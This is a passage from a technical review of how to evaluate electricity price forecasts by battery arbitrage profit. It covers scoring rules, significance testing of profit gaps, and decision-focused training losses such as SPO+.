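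The profits also don't clearly show that correlation caused the gain. HS includes the dependence between hours and QRM does not, yet their capture rates differed by at most 0.2 percentage points in both countries. Weron and Maciejowska nevertheless attribute QRM's poor results to the missing dependence. QRM overstated the risk of most trades, and a higher threshold could offset this. In Germany, its best $q$ was 50%, compared with 30% for HS. Both methods also fit their ARX models to only 182 days, which may explain why they chose less profitable hours than the point forecast even without operating costs.

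### Seven models with and without correlation

Hirsch and Ziel isolate the effect of correlation by giving three forecasts the same possible prices for each hour but combining them into paths in different ways. Their test covers 1,831 days in Germany, from 27 December 2018 to the end of 2023, with 2,500 paths a day. The simulated battery holds 10 MWh, takes one, two or four hours to fill, and is limited to one or two cycles a day. The operator maximises either expected profit or CVaR at the 50%, 75% or 90% level.

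The three matched forecasts come from DLENAR. This model extends LEAR with nonlinear relations between prices, demand and fuel costs, and predicts each hour's uncertainty as well as its price. DLENAR-IND treats the hours as independent, DLENAR-DEP uses the correlations in past data, and DLENAR-DWD estimates separate correlations for each weekday. LEAR-BS adds the errors of whole past days to a LEAR forecast, while LEAR-N draws errors from a normal distribution in which they are correlated across hours. Of the two simplest models, one draws past days at random and the other repeats last week's prices with past errors added.

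Hirsch and Ziel score whole paths with the energy score, among other measures. It has the same form as the CRPS but measures the distance between two 24-hour price paths instead of two prices. The last column of the table shows the share of days on which the four-hour battery, making up to one cycle, earned less than the 90% VaR forecast for its trades. If the risk forecast were accurate, this share would be 10%.

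| Model | MAE | CRPS | Energy score | Days below the VaR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random past days | 69.77 | 56.32 | 291.1 | 7% |
| Repeated week | 34.49 | 29.24 | 160.6 | 41% |
| LEAR-BS | 16.22 | 13.53 | 79.2 | 32% |
| LEAR-N | 16.34 | 13.22 | 77.3 | 22% |
| DLENAR-IND | 14.74 | 10.77 | 65.0 | 25% |
| DLENAR-DEP | 14.74 | 10.77 | 62.7 | 17% |
| DLENAR-DWD | 14.74 | 10.77 | 62.7 | 17% |

When the goal was expected profit, the DLENAR models earned the most, which agrees with the scores. For each hour, the three versions have the same average price, so comparing their profits cannot show which one has the right correlations. This illustrates why Hirsch and Ziel conclude that battery profit is not a strictly proper scoring rule, even with joint forecasts.

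Adding correlation lowered DLENAR's energy score by only 3.5%. Its variogram score, which compares the predicted and actual sizes of price differences between hours, fell by 21%. LEAR-BS had a better variogram score than DLENAR-IND, even though its forecasts of individual hours were much less accurate. A researcher who reports only the energy score could easily underestimate the importance of correlation.

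Modelling the correlation between hours also improved the forecasts of risk. The four-hour battery's profit fell below its VaR on 25% of days with DLENAR-IND, compared with 17% with DLENAR-DEP. Assuming independence apparently made the trades look too safe, probably because the operator could spread them over several hours. Spreading trades reduces risk much less when prices in neighbouring hours move together, as in the example with four buying and four selling hours.

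The usual test allows only one buying hour and one selling hour, so it misses this kind of diversification. For a one-hour battery, Hirsch and Ziel compared a single pair of bids with up to 24 bids a day. Schedules that maximised expected profit earned exactly the same either way. When the operator maximised CVaR, allowing more bids raised profits and reduced the number of idle days, especially with DLENAR-IND and the random past days at the 90% level. The single-pair test therefore overstated the benefit of modelling correlation for a battery that could split its trades.

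### A higher profit from underestimating risk

When the operator maximised CVaR at the 75% or 90% level, LEAR-BS earned the highest profits, although the DLENAR models had better scores. It also failed most clearly among the four leading types of forecast to meet the risk limits it set. Across all batteries at these two levels, profits fell below the predicted VaR 17 to 23 percentage points too often according to the study's table. The text gives the range as 11 to 23. (The table's caption reverses the meaning of the sign, but a rate that should be 10% cannot be 22 points too low.)

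Underestimating risk can raise profit because a cautious operator turns down trades that would make money on average. In the seven-path example, the correct CVaR for selling at noon is −1.65 EUR, so an operator limited to one pair stays idle. If the forecaster wrongly halves the distance of each path's profit from the mean, the CVaR rises to 4.48 EUR and the operator trades. The operator then earns 10.6 EUR on average, but is exposed to losses that the CVaR rule was meant to avoid.

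An owner who wanted the highest average profit would have no reason to maximise CVaR. Once the operator has chosen a cautious goal, ranking the forecasts by profit favours those that make the operator less cautious than intended. The price scores did not show this problem either. LEAR-BS and LEAR-N had similar CRPS and energy scores, but the four-hour battery's profit fell below its VaR on 32% of days with LEAR-BS and 22% with LEAR-N.

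Hirsch and Ziel therefore also score the risk forecasts themselves. They take the trades chosen with one model, score how well every model predicts the VaR and CVaR of those trades, and repeat this for all seven models' trades. Comparing each model's predictions only for its own trades would be unfair, because the models choose different trades and some trades are easier to predict. They score VaR and CVaR together because no suitable scoring rule exists for CVaR alone.

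The DLENAR models gave the best risk forecasts for every set of trades, including those chosen with LEAR-BS. The repeated week gave the worst, even for the trades chosen with it. But this check covers only the hours in which the battery traded, so it cannot show whether a forecast led the operator to miss a better trade in other hours.

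## How reliably does profit separate good forecasts from bad ones?

A battery's profit is usually enough to distinguish a good forecast from a very poor one, but it is much less reliable when two forecasts are close in quality. Many different forecasts lead to the same trades and so earn the same profit. Even when the trades differ, profits vary so much from day to day that a researcher may need years of data to tell a small advantage from luck.

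### Proper and strictly proper scores

A scoring rule turns a forecast and the outcome that followed into a number. Let $F$ be the distribution that the forecaster reports, $G$ the true distribution and $S(F,x)$ the score if the outcome is $x$, where lower is better. The rule is proper if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\,S(G,x)\le\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\,S(F,x)\quad\text{for every }F.$$

The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $F=G$. A forecaster gains nothing on average by misreporting under a proper rule, and if the rule is strictly proper, any false report makes the expected score worse.

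Suppose the price at 8 p.m. has a 70% chance of being higher than the price at 7 p.m., and the forecaster reports a probability $q$ for this. The squared score is $(1-q)^2$ if the later price is higher and $q^2$ otherwise. The absolute score is $1-q$ or $q$ in the same two cases. The hit-or-miss score is 0 if the hour the forecaster thought more likely to have the higher price does have it, and 1 otherwise. The table gives the average of each score.

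| Reported probability | Squared | Absolute | Hit-or-miss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 70% (true) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The squared score is strictly proper, because only the true probability reaches 0.21. The absolute score is not proper, because the forecaster can improve it by claiming to be certain. The hit-or-miss score is proper but not strictly proper, because no report scores better than the true probability, but every report above 50% scores equally well.

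The CRPS is strictly proper for the price distribution of a single hour, and the energy score is strictly proper for the joint distribution of all 24 hours. A battery's profit is more like the hit-or-miss score, because an operator who has to sell in one of the two evening hours earns the same with any forecast that ranks their prices correctly.

### Different forecasts, same trades

Hirsch and Ziel show that battery profit cannot be a strictly proper score. The optimisation uses the 24 forecast prices only to choose when the battery charges and discharges, so an imperfect forecast can lead to the same choice, and the same profit, as a perfect one.

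The simplest construction keeps the expected prices of the cheapest and most expensive hours and replaces all the others with arbitrary values in between. The table shows an example for a day shortened to 16 hours, in EUR/MWh. Only the forecasts for hours 2 and 15 are right.

| Hours | Real prices | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 20, 10, 20, 20 | 60, 10, 60, 60 |
| 5–8 | 85 in each hour | 15 in each hour |
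| 9–12 | 35 in each hour | 115 in each hour |
| 13–16 | 100, 100, 120, 100 | 60, 60, 120, 60 |

The forecast's MAE is 52.5 EUR/MWh, but a one-hour battery using it buys in hour 2, sells in hour 15 and earns 110 EUR per MWh before losses and costs, the same as the Oracle.

Now suppose a four-hour battery must charge in one block of four consecutive hours and discharge in another. Based on the forecast, the operator charges in hours 5–8, expecting to pay 15 EUR/MWh, and discharges in hours 9–12, expecting to receive 115. The actual prices are 85 and 35, so the trade loses 50 EUR per MWh of capacity. The Oracle charges in hours 1–4, discharges in hours 13–16 and earns 87.50 EUR. If the hours did not have to be consecutive, the operator would also use hours 2 and 15, but would still lose 10 EUR.

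A forecast can also be wrong about uncertainty without changing the trades. Suppose the true prices in the buying and selling hours each have a standard deviation of 20 EUR/MWh and a correlation of 0.9, while a forecast has the right means but gives standard deviations of 10 EUR/MWh and a correlation of 0.6. If the battery has no losses, the standard deviation of the profit per MWh is 8.9 EUR under both the true distribution and the forecast, so even an operator who wants to limit risk would judge this trade the same way. The CRPS would penalise the forecast for halving the standard deviation of each price.

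Researchers can build strictly proper scores that concentrate on part of a distribution, such as very high prices, but they choose that part in advance. In a battery test, the forecast determines which hours count. Hirsch and Ziel point out that the existing theory of weighted scores does not cover this case.

Ordinary models are unlikely to produce a forecast as odd as the one in the table, because a model that identifies the evening peak usually gets the neighbouring hours roughly right too. In Hirsch and Ziel's German test of risk-averse trading, the results for one-hour and two-hour batteries were fairly similar. So their proposition limits what a high profit can prove, but doesn't imply that profit rankings are usually wrong.

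### Does the test reward false forecasts?

When a battery trades with limit orders, prediction intervals that are too wide can earn more than correct ones. Profit can then reward a bad forecast, which is worse than failing to detect it. Unlimited bids avoid this problem, provided the operator plans with expected prices.

With such bids, a schedule's expected profit depends only on expected prices. An operator with an honest forecast of those prices chooses the schedule with the highest expected profit, so no false forecast can lead to a higher one.

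Mukherjee and Panda use the same fact to split expected regret into two parts. Let $J(P,z)$ be the profit of schedule $z$ at prices $P$, $J^*(P)$ the profit of the best schedule at those prices, $\mu$ the expected prices given everything known before the auction, and $\hat z$ the operator's schedule. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}]=\big(\mathbb{E}[J^*(P)]-J^*(\mu)\big)+\big(J^*(\mu)-J(\mu,\hat z)\big).$$

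The first part is the value of information that nobody has before the auction. The second is the loss due to the forecast, which is zero if the forecast equals $\mu$.

For example, suppose the operator buys 1 MWh for 30 EUR. The prices at 7 and 8 p.m. will be either 120 and 90 EUR/MWh or 90 and 110 EUR/MWh, with equal probability. The expected prices are 105 and 100 EUR/MWh, so an operator with an honest forecast sells at 7 p.m. and earns 75 EUR on average. The Oracle earns 85 EUR on average, and no forecaster could have avoided that 10 EUR of regret. Exaggerating the 7 p.m. price doesn't change the schedule, while exaggerating the 8 p.m. price enough to change it lowers the average profit to 70 EUR.

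This protection disappears if the operator plans with medians, as in the test by Lipiecki and Weron. Suppose the price at 7 p.m. will certainly be 100 EUR/MWh, and the price at 8 p.m. has a 70% chance of being 90 and a 30% chance of being 150. The median at 8 p.m. is 90, but the mean is 108. An operator who compares medians sells at 7 p.m. and earns 8 EUR/MWh less on average than by selling at 8 p.m. The forecaster could raise the profit by reporting a false median above 100. A researcher can remove this incentive by choosing the hours from the means of the same distributions.

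### When a different battery changes the ranking

In the Spanish test by Weron and Maciejowska, the operating cost changed the ranking of the eight methods that allow the battery to stay idle. The point forecast ranked first without operating costs but seventh at 40 EUR per cycle, while the averaged multiple-split forecast (MS-ave) rose from third to first. The risk thresholds were chosen in hindsight, which probably exaggerates this change, but some change makes sense because when cycles are expensive, profit also depends on identifying the days when the battery should not trade.

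The battery's efficiency can also matter. Mukherjee and Panda tested two models in the Indian day-ahead market, an ordinary regression and a model trained partly on trading losses. The table shows each model's regret in lakh rupees per MW per year (one lakh is 100,000). Lower regret is better.

| Round-trip efficiency | Regression | Model trained partly on trading losses |
|---|---:|---:|
| 80% | 3.27 | 3.20 |
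| 85% | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| 95% | 2.92 | 2.98 |

The ranking reverses at 95%, but the gaps are so small that they may be noise. The operator's attitude to risk had a clearer effect in Hirsch and Ziel's test. LEAR-BS earned the most under the stricter CVaR goals, but DLENAR-DEP came first at the milder 50% level.

### How much of a profit gap is luck?

TabPFN-TS-3's lead of 797 EUR over TabPFN-3 in Lipiecki and Weron's German test comes to only 0.44 EUR a day.

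A few unusual days can produce such a gap in profit. Suppose two models earn the same on every day of a five-year test except four. On those four days, one model predicts a price spike an hour off, and the battery sells at 300 EUR/MWh instead of 500. Each error costs about 200 EUR per MWh sold, so those four days would determine which model ranks higher.

To check whether the profit gap between two models is larger than chance would normally produce, a researcher can compare their profits day by day. Let $x_d=\pi_{A,d}-\pi_{B,d}$ be the difference on day $d$, and $\bar x$ its average over $D$ days. Pairing the days removes most of the variation, because both models earn a lot on volatile days and little on quiet ones. If each model's daily profit has a standard deviation of 80 EUR and the two profits have a correlation of 0.99, the differences have a standard deviation of only 11.3 EUR.

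The Diebold-Mariano test, which forecasters normally use to compare errors, divides the average difference by its standard error:

$$\mathrm{DM}=\frac{\bar x}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2/D}},\qquad \hat\sigma^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\gamma_k.$$

Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the daily differences, $\hat\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ days apart, and $K$ is the largest $k$ included. The covariances matter because one model may do better throughout a windy week, so the differences on those seven days are not independent. If the models are equally profitable in the long run, the statistic lies outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time.

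The block bootstrap also tests whether the gap is significant, but does so by resampling. Mukherjee and Panda draw random blocks of seven consecutive daily differences, with replacement, until they have a series as long as the original, and calculate its average. They repeat this 4,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages form a confidence interval, and the gap is significant at the 5% level if the interval excludes zero.

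### How many days does a comparison need?

Let $\delta$ be the true average gap per day. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, a test needs about

$$D\approx7.85\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

days, where $\sigma$ is the true value that $\hat\sigma$ estimates and 7.85 is $(1.96+0.84)^2$. Halving the gap quadruples the number of days.

The next table applies the formula to German profit gaps from Lipiecki and Weron's test. It treats the observed gaps as the true ones and assumes a $\sigma$ of 10 or 20 EUR, so the results only indicate orders of magnitude.

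| Comparison | Gap per day (EUR) | Days needed, $\sigma=10$ | Days needed, $\sigma=20$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TabPFN-TS-3 and TabPFN-3 | 0.44 | 4,120 | 16,480 |
| TabPFN-3 and DDNN | 0.81 | 1,190 | 4,750 |
| TabPFN-3 and Moirai-2 | 5.53 | 26 | 103 |

The test's 1,826 days are ample for the comparison with Moirai-2 and may be enough for the one with the DDNN. Under these assumptions, a researcher would need at least 11 years of test data to separate the two TabPFN models reliably.

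Even a small gap in profit can reflect a real difference between forecasts. In India, the simple average of three statistical forecasts earned 0.47 lakh rupees per MW per year more than the best of five models trained for the trading decision. The gap was about 0.7% of the Oracle's profit, but its 95% interval ran from 0.34 to 0.59 lakh. That interval implies a $\sigma$ of about 2.2 lakh, so around 170 days would be enough to detect a gap of this size, and the test covered 1,158 days.

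The differences were probably steadier there because the four-hour battery spread its trades over many quarter-hours and a price cap limited the spikes. On 53 later days, most of the models' differences from the average forecast were not significant. Assuming the same $\sigma$, a 53-day test could reliably detect only gaps above about 0.8 lakh.

Neither test fully solves the problem of rare spikes. If one spike accounts for most of the variance, the normal approximation behind the Diebold-Mariano test can be poor, and the bootstrap can only redraw spikes already in the sample. Another simple check is to remove the ten days with the largest differences and see whether the ranking changes.

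Eleven models form 55 pairs, so even if all the models were equally profitable, nearly three pairs would appear significant at the 5% level on average. A neural network's results also vary with its random starting values. In one set of Mukherjee and Panda's runs, the same network trained from three starting points had regrets of 3.10, 3.11 and 3.01 lakh.

### Which studies test their profit gaps?

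Significance tests are common in this literature, but most of them concern forecast errors.

| Study | What the tests compare | Test of profit gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Lipiecki and Weron | Absolute errors, squared errors and CRPS | No |
| Weron and Maciejowska | Actual and intended coverage of price intervals | No |
| Hirsch and Ziel | Forecast scores, including scores for risk forecasts | No |
| Serafin and Uniejewski | No significance tests | No |
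| Mukherjee and Panda | Daily regret | Yes |

Testing whether two forecasts differ in regret also tests whether they differ in profit, because the Oracle's profit cancels out when one regret is subtracted from the other. *A portfolio management of a small RES utility* (2022) instead applies the Diebold-Mariano test to errors in predicting a renewable producer's revenue under different trading strategies. This can show which strategy's revenue is easier to predict, but not which strategy earns more.

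In Lipiecki and Weron's results, all three TabPFN models had significantly smaller errors than the DDNN at the 1% level, in every market and on every measure. But it remains unclear whether the additional 1,485 EUR that TabPFN-3 earned in Germany was more than luck.

Weron and Maciejowska report strong evidence of significant financial benefits from their probabilistic strategies when trading is costly. In Germany, MS-ave gained about 1.50 EUR a day over the point forecast across 1,096 days. By the formula above, 1,096 days would be enough if $\sigma$ were 10 EUR but not if it were 20 EUR. Checking the daily profits from their simulation would settle the question with almost no extra work.

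### Should the user's profit decide?

*Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach* (2023) argues that profit is a universal measure because researchers can apply it to any forecast, whatever loss function produced it. Someone comparing a model trained on absolute errors with one trained on squared errors can use profit instead of choosing between MAE and RMSE. Profit also shows what the forecast is worth in use. At its extreme, this view makes statistical rankings unnecessary, and a firm could train the forecast and the trading decision together. Hirsch and Ziel consider the argument strongest when the application is stable.

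The opposing argument is that applications change. A firm may add a four-hour battery or enter another market, and a forecasting company sells the same forecast to many clients. The true distribution is useful for all of them, and it gets the best expected score under a strictly proper scoring rule, whichever battery a firm owns. Hirsch and Ziel see a strong case that a forecast with good scores will also do well across a range of decisions and continue to do well when the application changes.

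But all real forecasts are imperfect, and a better score does not guarantee a higher profit for a given user. In Germany, the averaged quantile regression machine (QRM-ave) had a slightly better (lower) CRPS for hourly prices than MS-ave. Yet at a cost of 40 EUR per cycle, QRM-ave earned 81.0% of the Oracle's profit, compared with 85.5% for MS-ave.

Even a firm with one battery and no plans to change it has less reason to rely on profit alone when profits are noisy, because past profit is then an uncertain guide to future profit. A day's trading with a one-hour battery tests only the choice of two hours, while an error score uses all 24 prices. When Mukherjee and Panda combined several forecasts, weights chosen from past profits did no better than equal weights. Such a firm should therefore give priority to profit when the difference in profit between forecasts is clearly larger than the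 noise. Otherwise, it has good reason to look at error scores too.

### What to do when the measures disagree

Hirsch and Ziel recommend combining strictly proper scores, diagnostics that match the decision, and economic results such as profit. They regard agreement among all three as strong evidence of a good model, and disagreement as a clue to the model's strengths and weaknesses.

One diagnostic is how often profit falls below the predicted VaR. Another is a Brier score for only the hours relevant to the battery's trades. Hirsch and Ziel multiply the battery's duration by its daily cycles to get $k$, then score how well the forecast identifies the $k$ cheapest hours and the $k$ most expensive hours that follow them. For $k=1$, DLENAR-DWD scored 0.74 and LEAR-BS 0.85, where lower is better and assigning every hour the same probability would score 0.96. LEAR-BS had the worse score even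 though it earned the most in the more cautious CVaR tests, so this score can reveal weaknesses that total profit does not.

Diagnostics of executed trades miss good decisions not to trade, because those decisions produce no profit to evaluate. A researcher can partly correct for this by calculating what the rejected trades would have earned.

If the model with better scores earns less, the first step is to test whether the profit gap could easily be luck. If it could, the scores are the better basis for choosing a model. If not, the scheduling rule may be the cause, for example because it uses medians or sets price limits badly. If correcting the rule does not remove the gap, the model with better scores probably forecasts poorly in the hours that matter for this battery.

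If a model earns more but has poor diagnostics, the choice depends on what the owner wants. An owner who has set a limit on losses should not accept LEAR-BS just because it earns more, since those losses occurred far more often than the model predicted. An owner interested only in average profit does not need the risk forecast and should compare the models again using schedules that maximise expected profit.

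If a model has worse scores but a clear profit advantage and sound diagnostics, a firm can reasonably use it for the battery in the test. Before using it for another battery, the firm should repeat the comparison with that battery's duration, efficiency and operating cost.

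## Should a model be trained to maximise battery profit?

Training a model for profit, known as decision-focused learning, can improve a simple forecast, but in the most demanding tests so far a plain average of ordinary forecasts did as well or better. Decision-focused learning fits the model to make the resulting battery schedule profitable, rather than to make the forecast errors small.

### The case for training on profit

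A regression fitted by minimising squared errors penalises a 10 EUR/MWh error equally at 11 a.m. and 7 p.m., even if the battery never trades at 11 a.m. A simple model cannot fit every hour well, so improving the fit in one hour often worsens it in another. Training on profit gives priority to the hours that determine the battery's schedule.

The argument for training on profit is weaker when a model is flexible enough to learn the expected prices. With unlimited bids, a schedule based on expected prices already earns the highest possible average profit, and training on squared error already steers a model towards those prices. Training on profit can therefore recover only what the ordinary model loses by being too simple or having too little data. Consistent with this, *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) reports gains particularly when the model's form could not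 represent the true relation, though it tested shortest-path and portfolio problems, not batteries.

### Regret as a training loss

If profit is the goal, the natural training loss is regret. With $J(P,z)$ again the profit of schedule $z$ at prices $P$, and $z^*(P)$ the best schedule at those prices, it is

$$\text{regret}(\hat P,P)=J\big(P,z^*(P)\big)-J\big(P,z^*(\hat P)\big).$$

Researchers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, but this does not work when the loss is regret. In gradient descent, the computer works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all the parameters in the direction that lowers it.

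In the earlier example, the real prices were 110 EUR/MWh at 7 p.m. and 90 at 8 p.m., and the forecasts were 99 and 101. An operator who has to sell 1 MWh from a full battery in one of these hours, without losses, chooses 8 p.m., and the regret is 20 EUR. Raising the 7 p.m. forecast to 100 changes neither the schedule nor the regret. Once it passes 101, the operator sells at 7 p.m. instead and the regret drops to zero. The gradient is zero on both sides of this jump, so it gives no information about which way to move the forecast.

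The same happens over a whole day. A one-hour battery that makes one cycle has 276 possible schedules, and each stays the best choice over a range of forecasts. Ties are a further problem because the regret depends on which tied schedule the computer happens to pick. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) describes a variant of the loss that breaks ties to rule out trivial solutions, such as a forecast that makes every schedule look equally good.

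### A surrogate loss

Elmachtoub and Grigas replace regret with a loss called SPO+. Mukherjee and Panda write it for a battery as

$$\ell(\hat P,P)=J^*(2\hat P-P)-2J(\hat P,z^*)+J^*(P),$$

where $J^*$ is the best profit at the given prices and $z^*$ is the Oracle's schedule. The prices $2\hat P-P$ are the forecast with its errors added a second time. If the Oracle's schedule is still the best at these exaggerated prices, the loss is zero. Otherwise, training raises the forecast in hours when the Oracle sells and the competing schedule does not, and lowers it where the opposite is true.

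The table covers the same two evening hours as before. The 8 p.m. forecast stays at 101 EUR/MWh, and the 7 p.m. forecast varies. The real price at 7 p.m. is 110 EUR/MWh.

| Forecast for 7 p.m. | Regret | SPO+ | Squared error at 7 p.m. |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99 | 20 | 24 | 121 |
| 100 | 20 | 22 | 100 |
| 102 | 0 | 18 | 64 |
| 106 | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 120 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

SPO+ falls by 2 for every euro added to the 7 p.m. forecast until it is 10 EUR above the 8 p.m. forecast, half the real difference. Ranking the hours correctly is therefore not enough to bring the loss to zero. Raising the forecast beyond that margin does not increase SPO+, but the squared error starts to rise again.

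SPO+ is never smaller than regret, and it is convex in the forecast, so training a linear model on it leaves no local minima worse than the global one. Elmachtoub and Grigas also prove that, under mild conditions, minimising the expected SPO+ loss minimises expected regret. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) extends this to limited data by showing how low the SPO+ loss must be to guarantee a given level of regret.

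### Smoothing the schedule

Another solution is to make the schedule change gradually as the forecast changes. The computer adds random noise to the forecast many times, finds the best schedule each time and averages the schedules. If the noise in each evening hour has a standard deviation of 10 EUR/MWh, the battery sells at 7 p.m. in 44% of the draws when the forecast for that hour is 99 EUR/MWh, and in 47% when it is 100. The perturbed Fenchel-Young loss lets training use this small change by comparing the average schedule with the Oracle's.

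*Perturbed Decision-Focused Learning for Modeling Strategic Energy Storage* (2024) applies this idea to batteries. It argues that the method suits arbitrage better than reinforcement learning, which learns by slow trial and error and has difficulty keeping within the battery's limits. *A Decision-Focused Predict-then-Bid Framework for Strategic Energy Storage* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also includes the auction in training. Its model predicts prices, an optimisation turns them into bids, and a simulated market clearing determines which bids succeed. On New York data, this approach earned more than the existing methods in the comparison.

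### Adjusting an ordinary loss

A cheaper option is to keep the battery out of the training and change the error measure. Serafin and Weron do this for a regression that directly predicts the price difference between two hours after losses. If $y$ is the real difference and $\hat y$ the forecast, their directional loss is

$$|y-\hat y|+\max(0,-3y\hat y).$$

The second term penalises predicting the wrong sign, which would lead the operator to buy at the higher price and sell at the lower one. If the real difference is 10 EUR/MWh, forecasts of 25 and −5 are both off by 15, but the loss is 15 for the first and 165 for the second.

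Serafin and Weron chose the factor of 3 arbitrarily, and the strength of the penalty depends on the units. In cents per kWh, the same two losses would be 1.5 and 3.0, so the loss for a wrong sign would be only twice as large, instead of eleven times. They also standardise prices before fitting, which includes subtracting the mean, but do not say whether they calculate the loss on the standardised or the original scale. On the standardised scale, the penalty would apply when the forecast is on the wrong side of the average difference rather than the wrong side of zero.

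Smets, Toubeau and colleagues (2025), in *Value-oriented price forecasting for arbitrage strategies of Energy Storage Systems*, put price differences into the loss another way. With $e_n$ the error in period $n$ of a forecast covering $N$ periods, one version is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[(1-A)\,|e_n|^p+A\sum_{k=1}^{N-n}|e_{n+k}-e_n|^p\right].$$

A forecast that is 30 EUR/MWh too high throughout has no error in its price differences, so the second part is zero. The weight $A$ sets how much the differences count, and the exponent $p$ sets how heavily large errors count. Smets and colleagues train 100 networks with random values of $A$ and $p$, simulate the battery with each network's forecasts on separate validation data, and keep the most profitable network. Maciejowska and colleagues suggested Corr-f and Cov-e as training losses, which would also reward forecasts that get the shape of the day's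 prices right.

### Large gains over weak baselines

In an early test on storage, *Electricity Price Prediction for Energy Storage System Arbitrage*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on the sum of a surrogate regret based on SPO+ and a weighted squared error. They used six years of prices from PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. The battery earned 29.86 USD a day, 47% more than the 20.33 it earned when they trained the same network on squared error alone. The Oracle earned 30.71.

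However, the network trained on squared error was a poor baseline. Its RMSE was 0.320, while the combined loss with a heavier squared-error weight reached 0.144. Training on squared error alone should have done at least as well on that measure, so training probably stopped far too early. A random forest, fitted without any information about the battery, earned 28.94 USD a day, only 3% less than the profit-trained network.

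Even the size of that lead is unclear. It is 0.92 USD a day when calculated from the daily incomes, 0.48 from the reported regrets, and about 0.24 from the reported annual gain of 87.78 USD. Sang and colleagues also chose the test days at random from the six years, so the models learned partly from days after the test days, data that no operator would have.

Smets and colleagues tested their method in the Belgian balancing market, where the operator replans every quarter-hour. The table gives profits for November and December 2020 in EUR per MW per quarter-hour. The "tuned error loss" varies $p$ and the weight on later periods but leaves out price differences.

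| Storage | Absolute error | Squared error | Tuned error loss | With price differences | Perfect foresight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One-hour battery, ageing costs | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 2.08 |
| One-hour storage, no ageing costs | 1.32 | 1.58 | 1.66 | 1.84 | 4.28 |
| Four-hour storage, no ageing costs | 1.63 | 2.18 | 2.16 | 2.62 | 4.86 |

The study's reported gains of 13% to 176% are relative to a benchmark that calculates prices from the available balancing offers. The network trained on the loss with price differences made 88%, 16% and 20% more profit than the better of the two ordinary networks. The 88% is so large partly because ageing costs used up about 80% of the trading income, so a small increase in income raised the remaining profit a lot.

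The comparison also changes both the training loss and the selection criterion, since Smets and colleagues selected the ordinary networks by error and their own by profit. They selected the networks trained with the tuned error loss by profit too, and these earned less than the networks trained with price differences in all three cases. Training with price differences therefore seems to help, although two months in a balancing market are weak evidence of the size of the gain in the day-ahead auction.

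### Which loss earned most in Germany?

Serafin and Weron compared their directional loss with squared, absolute, percentage and pinball losses in the German day-ahead market from 2021 to 2024. They assumed an operating cost of 100 EUR per cycle, based on battery cells that cost 300 EUR/kWh and last 3,000 cycles. The directional loss and the pinball loss for low quantiles gave the most consistently high profit per trade and Sharpe ratio.

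The loss function that gave the highest total profit depended on the year. In 2022, the model of price differences trained on squared error earned the most, whether a cycle cost 50 or 100 EUR. At 50 EUR, the model trained on the directional loss earned the most in 2023 and 2024, and no model was clearly best in 2021. When cycles were free, the models that traded most often earned the most.

The directional model was among those that traded least, which can raise profit per trade without any improvement in choosing hours. The study tried profit thresholds as low as 40 EUR, well below the 100 EUR cost, so models could accept trades that lost money. With a threshold of 50 EUR, the Oracle accepts a trade worth 55 EUR and loses 45 EUR. A model that predicts 49 EUR for the same trade avoids the loss by not trading. Some models therefore beat the Oracle on profit per trade in 2021. The total profits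 at a cost of 50 EUR and a similar threshold are better evidence, and they suggest that the directional model has a modest advantage that does not hold every year.

### A comparison with stronger forecasts

Mukherjee and Panda tested decision-focused learning against tougher competition: a regression, a LASSO model, gradient boosting (a sequence of small decision trees) and the simple average of those three. They tried five variants of decision-focused learning, all of which include a squared-error term. The table shows regret for the ordinary forecasts and four of the variants. Of these four, only the plain SPO+ regression gets its average price from profit training. The other three get just the shape of the day from it and take the average price from the ordinary regression. For India, they chose training settings on a validation year from July 2022 to June 2023 and tested on July 2023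 to August 2026. For Germany, the validation year was 2015 and the test period was 2016–2017.

| Forecast | India, validation | India, test | Germany, validation | Germany, test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average of the three ordinary forecasts | 4.08 | 2.43 | 2,024 | 2,257 |
| LASSO | 5.24 | 2.71 | 2,217 | 2,321 |
| SPO+ neural network | 6.61 | 2.90 | 2,203 | 2,425 |
| Gradient boosting | 5.69 | 2.94 | 2,456 | 2,731 |
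| SPO+ regression | 6.55 | 3.09 | 2,151 | 2,689 |
| SPO+ regression, ordinary average price | 4.86 | 3.10 | 2,155 | 2,702 |
| Ordinary regression | 4.45 | 3.17 | 2,631 | 3,041 |
| Smoothed loss | 5.56 | 3.50 | – | – |

*Regret per MW per year, in lakh rupees for India and EUR for Germany.*

In Germany, all three variants trained on profit had significantly lower regret than the ordinary regression, by 339 to 617 EUR. In India, only the neural network did. But the average of the ordinary forecasts had the lowest regret in both markets. Its lead over the SPO+ network was significant in India but not in Germany, where the 95% interval ran from −9 to 346 EUR.

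Training the SPO+ network for 13 times as many steps raised its regret in the Indian test from 2.89 to 3.10 lakh, apparently because the model fitted chance patterns in the training days. On the 53 later days, the ordinary regression had the lowest regret.

The Indian test is not entirely fair, because Mukherjee and Panda had found the average in earlier exploratory work on the same data. They also limit their conclusion to the variants they tried. Larger networks might do better, and Mukherjee and Panda cite a 2026 study by Alkhulaifi and co-authors that reports strong results for storage.

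### Objections to profit-trained forecasts

A forecast trained to maximise profit may no longer give believable prices. Adding the same amount to every hour's forecast barely changes the battery's schedule, so training with SPO+ hardly corrects the general price level. In India, the SPO+ regression's forecasts were about 2,450 rupees/MWh too high on average in the validation year. Anyone using them to value a power plant's output would have greatly overvalued it. The error also reduced the battery's profit, because lowering the forecasts to the market's price cap flattened the evening peaks.

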